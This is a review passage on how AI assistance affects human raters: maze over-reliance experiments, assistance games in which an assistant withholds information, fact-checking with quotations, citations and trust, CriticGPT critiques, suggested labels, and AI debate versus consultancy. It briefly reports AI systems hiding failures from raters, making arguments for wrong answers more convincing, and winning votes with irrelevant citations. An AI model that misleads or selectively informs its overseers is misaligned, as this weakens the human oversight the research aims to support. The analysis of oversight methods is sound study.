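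In the first study, some of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which had 50 squares on each side. The estimate for medium mazes leaned towards a benefit, so the result doesn't rule one out.

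The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions describe the same route, but a reader has to trace it through the maze step by step. People who saw the written directions over-relied more than people who saw the highlighting, and no less than people who saw only the suggested exit. In a third, exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw it.

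A fourth study, with 114 people, varied the reward instead. Participants over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, slightly more than in the first three studies. For a participant who would otherwise accept every suggestion, perfect checking would therefore raise expected earnings by 12.5 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.25 cents at the lower one.

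Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance, including any mistakes that people would have made unaided. This probably inflates the over-reliance rates, especially in the hardest mazes, but it doesn't easily explain why they differed between people who solved mazes of the same size.

It is less clear that the results carry over to rating text. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its explanation contained a visible mistake, a route through a wall. A language model's explanation of a false claim may contain no such obvious mistake. For example, the invented explanation that dated *Moonwalker* to the *Thriller* period is easy to read and contains no sign that the date is wrong. To help people rate text, an explanation would have to make errors easier to find, and an easy-to-read explanation may not do that.

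Paid raters may also gain less from checking than the maze solvers did, because a flat rate per task pays nothing extra for a correct label.

### When an assistant should hold something back

If more information can harm a judgement, an AI assistant might sometimes help by showing less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility mathematically. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it gives her a less informative view, in Blackwell's sense, than it could have given with the same effect on everything else.

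If the human reasons perfectly and the assistant knows nothing that she couldn't see for herself, the assistant always has a best strategy that doesn't interfere with what she sees, which matches Blackwell's result. This no longer holds if the assistant knows more than she does and can't simply tell her. In one example, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant removes those that won't work with her other software. If she knows why versions are missing, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

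The assistant has another reason to interfere when people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to e^(β × value). A higher β means fewer mistakes. With two options and β = 1, this matches the Bradley–Terry model, so people often pick the worse option when the options are close in value and rarely when they are far apart.

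In one example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values. A short summary identifies only which setting is better, so for a user who reads only the summary, that setting's expected value is 4.

| What the user reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value of the choice |
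|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary gives the better result, though by less than 2%. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any positive β, however large, the best assistant has to interfere in some situation, even if neither side has private information. They do not show that such situations are common.

They explain the example by saying the manual page is complicated and easy to misread, but their formula has no term for length or difficulty. The user makes more mistakes with the manual page only because the exact values turn half of the decisions into close calls. The model therefore leaves out the reading time that the time-budget illustration depends on.

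They also simulated a choice among five products in which the assistant could hide some of them. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as possible, because this in effect made the choice for her. Hiding products did more harm as she chose more carefully, because it also removed information that only she had. The study involved no real people, so we can't tell from it how error-prone a rater would have to be before an assistant should start hiding options.

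The proofs also assume that the assistant shares the human's goal, which developers can't assume of a model whose output is being rated. In Lang and colleagues' example, the agent also shows the rater less, but because the rater would mark down a visible failure. If a rater needs a shortened view, the model being judged should not choose what to leave out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they withhold something and let the user override it. On a rating screen, that would mean marking what the short version omits and letting the rater open the full record.

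## Do sources and quoted evidence help raters check facts?

Adding evidence, such as search results or verbatim quotations, to a rating screen seems safe, because even an irrelevant or badly chosen quotation shows what a source says. Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), backed their answers with passages from web pages, and raters saw those passages when they judged the answers.

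The most detailed comparison of raters with and without sources and quoted evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output.

### The sentences and the fact-checking assistant

The raters judged 1,918 single sentences from responses that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They could see the whole response each sentence came from. They chose from several options, such as "Disputed" and "Unsupported", which the researchers merged into accurate and inaccurate. For the gold labels, three people trained in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the majority answer counted as correct.

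The researchers recruited raters from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters worked in paid one-hour sessions and were told to put quality before quantity. All of them could search the web, including those without an assistant. In the first wave, 475 unassisted raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

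1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web, with about five results per query, until it had enough to judge each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations, which had to match the search results word for word.
4. It wrote a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations, and gave a verdict on the claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim did.

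The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict among the rest, usually about 33 outputs. The assistant's confidence was the share of these remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

The assistant alone got 87.7% of the sentences right, compared with 75.1% for a typical unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore used human ratings for those 280 sentences and kept the assistant's verdicts on the other 1,638. When the human ratings were a majority vote of unassisted raters, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. They picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may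 be smaller on new ones.

### Ten versions of the screen

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten versions of the task at once, with different raters in each. One group had no assistance. Eight groups saw some part of the assistant's output, and the tenth saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers call this last version a debate. All nine assisted groups saw warnings that the material could be misleading.

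| What the raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Five other combinations of explanation, verdict and confidence | Between 67.3% and about 71% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% |

One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which fits the paper's other figures.

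The quotations came from the search results, so raters who saw both had no more facts than raters who saw only the search results. If the quotations helped, they probably did so by saving raters the work of finding the relevant lines.

Only the display with quotations did significantly better than no assistance (p = 0.023). A useless display would produce a difference at least this large about 2.3% of the time, but Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unassisted group and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If all nine displays were useless and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.023 or lower about 19% of the time. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by nine, which gives 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

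The evidence that quotations work better than fuller displays is also weak. Raters with quotations did significantly better than those who saw the overall verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.043) and those who saw the debate (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than any of the other six assisted groups. These overall scores alone are only modest evidence that quotations help.

### When the assistance is right and when it is wrong

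The fuller displays had two large and opposite effects, so they look harmless on average. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern with a much weaker AI. In its experiment, 80 Prolific workers judged 20 claims each, with no time limit. Half of the claims were true. All came from a dataset of claims written to fool people, using facts from Wikipedia, so the correct labels were known from the start.

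One group of 16 people saw only the claims. A second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for each claim, a third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and a fourth saw both. A fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations with the same ten paragraphs as input, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

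The table splits the results of both studies by whether the AI's verdict was right. Results for people who never saw the verdict are split in the same way, so that groups can be compared on the same kinds of item.

| Study and display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain: no assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain: quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Jain: quotations, explanation and verdicts | about 88% | about 43% |
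| Si: claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Si: Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Si: explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Si: paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Si: explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The two approximate figures are conversions from the regression results that Jain and colleagues report and from that display's overall score of 69.8%.

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its explanation and verdicts did much worse than people with no help. Both groups judged the same sentences, so this is over-reliance in the strict sense. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The p-value was below 0.001 for both the display in the table and the version that added a confidence score, and both results remain significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

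Some shorter displays, including the verdict alone and the explanation without verdicts, did not produce a significant drop, but this doesn't show that they are safe. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw them still scored roughly four to eight points below the unassisted group, and the study may have been too small to confirm a drop of that size.

The evidence on quotations is also uncertain. Raters who saw them did slightly better than unassisted raters even when the AI was wrong, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and a true loss of about five points would also fit the data. The result is still encouraging because the quotations came from an output that agreed with the AI's majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, raters were reading material the AI had selected while reaching the wrong answer.

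In both studies, the best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same while the AI improved, people in Jain's study would do better with quotations alone than with the display with explanation and verdicts until the AI was right about 72% of the time. In Si's study, people would do better with paragraphs than with explanations until the AI was right about 70% of the time. The AI was right on only 60.5% of Jain's 280 sentences, so people did better with quotations alone. It was right on 78% of Si's claims, and people did about equally well with explanations (74%) and paragraphs (73%).

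Not far above those break-even points, there is little reason to ask the rater at all. On the same assumption, the AI alone would be more accurate than a rater who saw the full display once it was right about 77% of the time in Jain's study, or 73% in Si's. People who read GPT-3.5's explanations in Si's study were less accurate than GPT-3.5 alone. Similarly, in Jain's study, some fuller displays beat quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident, but the assistant alone did even better on those sentences.

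This calculation is rough, because a better AI would probably make different mistakes, and people might trust it differently. It also covers only accuracy, and developers may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as not wanting to train one AI entirely on another's judgements.

### Evidence and explanations together

In Si's study, people who saw both the evidence paragraphs and the explanation, and so could check one against the other, did no better overall than people who saw only the paragraphs. When the explanation was wrong, those who saw both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for those who saw only the paragraphs. Jain's raters also did worse in such cases when the display added an explanation and verdicts to the quotations.

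Si's participants paid some attention to the paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim with both the paragraphs and the explanation, 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs alone and 1.0 minute with the explanation alone. When participants with both overruled a wrong explanation, 63.5% of their written reasons relied on the paragraphs. Those who did not overrule it may have read the paragraphs with the AI's conclusion already in mind.

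The raters can't have read all ten paragraphs in full, since they averaged 188 words each and would take nearly eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The screen highlighted keywords, and raters probably looked for matches and read around them. This can fail when the relevant line is missing, and for about a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs did not contain all the facts needed to judge them. Accuracy was lower on those claims.

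Showing arguments for both sides removed the over-reliance in Si's study, but people then benefited less when the original explanation was right. They had to decide which argument was better, and GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for a false claim by making up a fact. Jain's debate display also produced no sign of over-reliance, but its raters had the lowest overall score of the ten groups. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained their assistant to argue both sides. They also note that the debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, so raters may have given up on it.

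Si's study is small, and each participant saw only four or five claims on which the explanation was wrong, so the exact percentages in that column are uncertain. Evidence also helped more in this study than it would in many rating jobs, because the comparison group could rely only on what they already knew. Accuracy rose from 59% with the claim alone to 73% with paragraphs. In Jain's study, where unassisted raters could search the web, quotations improved accuracy by only six points. The expected benefit of evidence therefore depends on whether raters would otherwise have time to search for themselves.

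### What happens as raters gain practice

Jain and colleagues report a larger benefit from quotations in a follow-up. They collected more ratings with the quotation display and let people from earlier waves take part. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when they used these raters' majority vote on the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters (p = 0.001).

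This comparison is less clean than the one in the second wave because the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, when raters had less practice and each sentence received fewer votes than in the follow-up. Results from a third wave suggest that these differences matter. Unassisted raters in that wave reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, only one point below the follow-up raters who had quotations. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts raised overall accuracy to 90.3%, a gain about half as large as the one credited to quotations, even though each sentence had fewer votes than in the follow-up.

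The third wave also compared three kinds of assistance with this stronger unassisted group. Neither quotations nor the display with quotations, explanation and verdicts made a significant difference. Raters who saw all of this plus the confidence score did worse than unassisted raters, at 70.0% against 74.1% (p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues conclude that people improved with practice and no longer needed the help. This is plausible, since a rater who has learned to search well gains little from seeing someone else's search results. But the people who came back for a third round may also have been more motivated or more able, which would explain part of the improvement.

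The third wave is probably a better guide to experienced paid raters than the second, but it doesn't settle how quotations would affect them, because they may have less time. Quotations that are redundant for a rater who can search could help one who doesn't have time to.

The task was also easier in one respect than rating a whole response, because someone had already chosen the sentence to check. A rater with a long answer has to decide which claims to check, and checking 20 sentences at the first-wave pace would take 48 minutes. A screen could show quotations for every sentence, which Jain and colleagues did not test, but the rater would then have to choose among the quotations too.

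### Paying for accuracy

In the maze experiments described earlier, a larger bonus for correct answers made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Jain and colleagues tried a similar incentive with new raters, offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it, while raters with quotations scored 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it. With the bonus, quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. Unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, though this gain was barely significant (p = 0.049).

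Raters still relied too much on the explanation and verdicts when they could earn the bonus. When the AI was wrong, those who saw that display scored about 40%, compared with 67.1% for unassisted raters who could also earn the bonus. So low motivation wasn't the only problem, although the bonus may have been a poor test of motivation. Raters had to score 80% to earn it, on a set of sentences where the average was about 70%, so some may have felt that the target was out of reach. A bonus for each correct rating would have rewarded every extra check.

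### Links beside an AI's answer

Many chatbots already show sources as links next to a finished answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions after seeing a response from Theta, a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources.

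Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, which agrees with the two studies above. Sources were more useful. They made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

Kim's experiment shows that sources can reduce the harm from a wrong AI answer. It doesn't show that people given a wrong answer with sources do as well as people given no AI answer, because everyone in the experiment saw one. The result is therefore compatible with Jain's finding that people who saw evidence, explanation and verdicts did badly when the AI was wrong.

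Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with wrong answers that had no explanation. When Si's participants judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it.

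This clue may become less useful as models improve. Only three of Kim's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and a more capable model may contradict itself less often. Wen and colleagues found in the RLHF experiment described earlier that training can make arguments for wrong answers more consistent without making the answers right.

Sources and explanations also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. If raters react the same way, adding links could lead them to stop checking sooner.

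### Do people open the sources?

A link can help someone check a claim only if they follow it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which participants hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references on every platform. They were most active on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

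These were users rather than raters. Low click rates also don't prove carelessness, because someone who already knows the answer has no need to open a source. But people may also treat the presence of a citation as a reason to trust the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this by showing people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

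Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. This could mean that checking exposed bad sources, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. The experiment assigned the citations but let participants choose whether to check them, so it can't show which explanation is right.

More effort doesn't necessarily help people notice invalid references either. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who saw references spent longer on their first search task and clicked more. The researchers expected them to notice invalid references, but found no significant relationship between invalid references in that task and how much people trusted the result.

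Citations can affect the preference labels used to train AI systems. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between answers from AI systems that search the web, and classified each citation by whether it supported the associated claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward citations largely regardless of what the sources contain.

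Expert raters may be less easily swayed by citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. After accounting for each answer's length and how much content it had that the other lacked, they found that the researchers preferred a wider range of sources but, for a given range, fewer citations. Increasing the range of sources by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data) raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points, while increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered it by 3.5 points.

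This conflicts with *Search Arena* less than it seems to. Hou and colleagues held the range of sources constant when they estimated the effect of extra citations, so an extra citation in their analysis often means citing the same source again. Citing a new source would increase both the number of citations and the range of sources, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The studies also covered different people and questions, and neither shows that citations caused the votes.

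In a second dataset of 169 choices by people with PhD-level expertise, Hou and colleagues found that raters penalised mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. This penalty is sensible, but a rater can spot a missing reference without opening any source. The raters had access to the cited papers, but we can't tell from the votes how often they read them.

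## Do AI critiques, suggested labels and debates help raters?

Critiques, suggested labels and debates show raters an AI's opinion, whereas quotations and search results leave raters to draw their own conclusions. Critiques, labels and debates also direct raters' attention in different ways.

A critique often singles out a particular line, so the rater can check that line instead of searching the whole answer. If the critique is wrong, the rater wastes time on sound text or reports a flaw that isn't there. A critique also doesn't draw attention to flaws the AI missed. A suggested label is a verdict that the rater can accept or change. It doesn't show the rater where to look, and accepting it takes less effort than checking it. A debate draws attention to the points where the two sides disagree, but the rater has to read two arguments.

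### Critiques and the search for flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI in which labellers had unlimited time to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by a language model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. They could copy a critique into their answer with one click and then edit it.

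Labellers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the summaries written by the same model that wrote the critiques, compared with 54% for labellers working alone. Writers planted a subtle flaw in some summaries and later judged what the labellers had reported, to test whether the extra flaws were real.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
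| Reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid reports barely changed, but labellers made more reports, so false alarms also rose. These figures imply an increase from about 0.23 to 0.39 false alarms per summary. The true numbers may be lower, because the writers were judging criticism of their own summaries and may have rejected some valid reports.

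Assisted labellers also seem to have searched less for themselves. They copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted labellers found in total. Since their own total was only about half again as large, they must have written roughly half as many critiques themselves as unassisted labellers did. This saved effort when the model had already listed what they would have found, but they may have overlooked some flaws that the model missed.

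The critiques added little or no time overall. In an earlier trial, labellers averaged 6.3 minutes per summary whether they saw no critiques or eight. With four critiques they took 5.8 minutes, but found fewer flaws than with eight. Adding supporting quotations saved a little under a minute but didn't help labellers find more flaws. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

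### Real and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to criticise code. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review, so the results may not apply to a rater with a three-minute deadline.

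Contractors had planted subtle bugs in some of the code, and CriticGPT caught many more of these than the human reviewers did. Other code contained natural bugs that a rater had already found during ordinary work. Contractors compared reviews of this code without knowing who had written them. They preferred reviews written with CriticGPT's help to unassisted human reviews 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own reviews to unassisted human reviews 62.8% of the time.

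Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by people working alone.

One review shows why this filtering matters. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are in a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged the code's check of the file's location as insecure. It also listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, and exaggerated how serious this was. A rater who accepted both comments as written would mark the code down too much.

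Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs, but also contained more false or trivial claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust CriticGPT to make an average of two to five comments, but they did not know which setting would produce the best labels.

The best length for a critique probably depends on how much time the rater has. In a hypothetical example, an answer has one real flaw. A short critique has two comments, and the flaw is covered in one of them half the time. A long critique has five comments, and the flaw is covered in one of them 70% of the time. The rater checks the comments in random order, spends 40 seconds on each, and always recognises the flaw when checking the comment that covers it.

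| Time for checking | Chance of a catch with the short critique | Chance of a catch with the long critique |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds (2 checks) | 50% | 28% |
| 200 seconds (5 checks) | 50% | 70% |

Putting the most promising comments first would help hurried raters if the AI can identify them. The example also leaves out reading time, which can be substantial. In CriticGPT's training data, model-written critiques were about three-quarters as long as the answers they criticised.

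### Choosing the better answer

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better preference labels. Both OpenAI teams also tested whether critiques helped people choose between answers, and neither found a clear benefit.

Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on a comparison task, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the gold label. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and could have been due to chance. The gold label may have understated the benefit, because a rater who used a critique to spot a flaw that the five people had missed could be marked wrong.

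McAleese and colleagues used test results as a more reliable gold label. They gave contractors pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program and could not run the code. Seeing critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their choices. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working program for each problem, and the researchers suspect that the remaining bugs were too hard for a critic that made only one attempt.

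Another of their results looks more favourable but is hard to interpret. They ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. But CriticGPT had picked out the first group of answers as suspect, so they were probably worse to begin with, and no gold label showed how many of the lower ratings were right.

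Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A current critic would probably find many bugs that CriticGPT missed, so the null results on choices may not hold for newer systems.

### Suggested labels

Many datasets now start with AI-suggested labels that people then review. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 US crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors, and experts had established the correct values. Workers spent about 55 seconds per table on average.

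The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggested figure. Workers got 66% to 68% of the seven right, which is modest given that rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%.

Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work led them to accept more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues present the first result as a warning about mental shortcuts. These workers' overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The requirement might look better with a more accurate AI, because workers would see fewer wrong suggestions that they could miss and more correct ones that they could reject by mistake.

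What workers caught depended heavily on the type of error:

| Problem with the suggested figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Did not meet the definition in the instructions | 31% |

Workers could catch the first two problems by comparing the figure with the table, but they had to understand the rules to catch the third. The suggestion may have encouraged them to check only whether the number matched, or the rules may have been hard to apply. The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether suggestions made the labels better or worse overall.

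Workers were no more suspicious after three wrong suggestions in a row than after three correct ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect either. Workers who disliked AI and automation were more accurate than those who liked them, because the extra wrong figures they caught outweighed their extra false alarms. However, fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on these attitudes.

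People can also give too much weight to an AI's suggestion even when they have already worked out the answer. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used AI drafts to write training data for a customer-support chatbot. Drafts that contained made-up information lowered the quality of the finished text. Some participants added the AI's text to a correct answer of their own, even when the two conflicted.

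### Does more agreement mean better labels?

Raters tend to agree with an AI's label more often when they see it. This could be because the label corrects their mistakes or because they defer to it. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on both possibilities. Trained judges at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) read sentences from AI answers, each alongside a passage it cited, and decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support.

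Judges chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time on 22 topics they labeled from scratch, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw GPT-4o's label first. Some of the increase could be due to the different topics.

Agreement rose most on the middle label. When GPT-4o labeled a case "partial support", judges working from scratch agreed 33% of the time, while judges who saw its label agreed 59% of the time. But the share of cases that GPT-4o labeled "full support" and the judge labeled "no support" hardly changed, at 5.9% from scratch and 6.3% with the label shown. Judges apparently still overruled what they saw as blatant mistakes but accepted GPT-4o's label on closer calls.

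An independent judge then reassessed 537 of the disagreements from scratch:

| How the original judge worked | Independent judge matched GPT-4o | Independent judge matched the original judge |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| With GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% |

If the independent judge is taken as correct, GPT-4o was right more often than the NIST judges when they disagreed, so deferring to it would have improved the labels somewhat. If the 16-point rise in agreement came from judges deferring to GPT-4o on typical disagreements, they would have corrected a mistake in 51% of these cases and abandoned a correct label in 31%. Accuracy would then have risen by only about three points.

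Judges also seem to have been not very good at telling when to defer to GPT-4o. When they still disagreed with it, they were right 37% of the time, only slightly more than the 31% among judges who worked from scratch. If they had deferred mainly when GPT-4o was right, they should have been right in most of the remaining disagreements.

This evidence suggests a small improvement and a good deal of anchoring, but it is far from conclusive. The independent judge and GPT-4o were both more lenient than the NIST judges, which may explain some of their agreement with each other. More importantly, nobody reassessed the cases where the NIST judge and GPT-4o agreed, which would include any wrong labels the judges had accepted. A better test would randomly assign the same sentences to judges with and without the AI's label, then check agreements as well as disagreements.

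The suggested label could still help with inattention. Thakur and colleagues found that judges sometimes missed support that appeared in the middle or at the end of a passage. A suggested label that conflicts with their own might prompt them to reread the passage.

### Debates when judges can open the text

Debate is meant to protect a judge from a persuasive but wrong argument by giving someone else a reason to attack it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version with human debaters. Professional writers argued for the right or wrong answer to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and quoted short passages as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to answer each question and earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

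All workers could open the story. Some also saw quotations, and others saw both quotations and arguments. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding arguments gave no further benefit.

Workers may hardly have read the arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length would take about 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, but adding them raised the median time only from 54 to 57 seconds. Workers may also have read the arguments instead of the story. Those who said in a later survey that they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

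The short time limit doesn't explain the result by itself. In a pilot, accuracy was about the same with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then allowed five minutes per judgement and added a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a group who had taken a trial. Under the original payment rules, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when the arguments were added, and 72.2% when the counter-arguments were added as well. None of these differences was significant.

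Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason either, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Debates when judges can't read the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports a better result. Judges in the study had to rely on debaters who knew the story. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct only half the time.

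Parrish's group compared debate with giving judges the story and useful quotations, while Michael's group compared it with a single advocate who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate could therefore beat Michael's baseline without being any better than evidence alone. Both results would make sense if arguments help mainly when judges can't consult the evidence themselves. Jain's raters, who could search the web, also did poorly with two opposing fact-checks.

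An opponent is more useful when the judge can't see the text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that many mistakes in Michael's consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who knows the story can bring that evidence out. The judge still needs to know that a quotation is genuine, which was easy to check on Parrish's screen because clicking a quotation highlighted it in the story.

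Debater skill also mattered. Michael and colleagues found that judgements were better in debates but worse in consultancies when the debaters were humans rather than less skilled AIs. McAleese and colleagues cite a similar result for debates between AI models from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), in which judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate. A skilled advocate may therefore help judges only when there is an equally skilled opponent.

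Two later studies also compared debate with consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy.

| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
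|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

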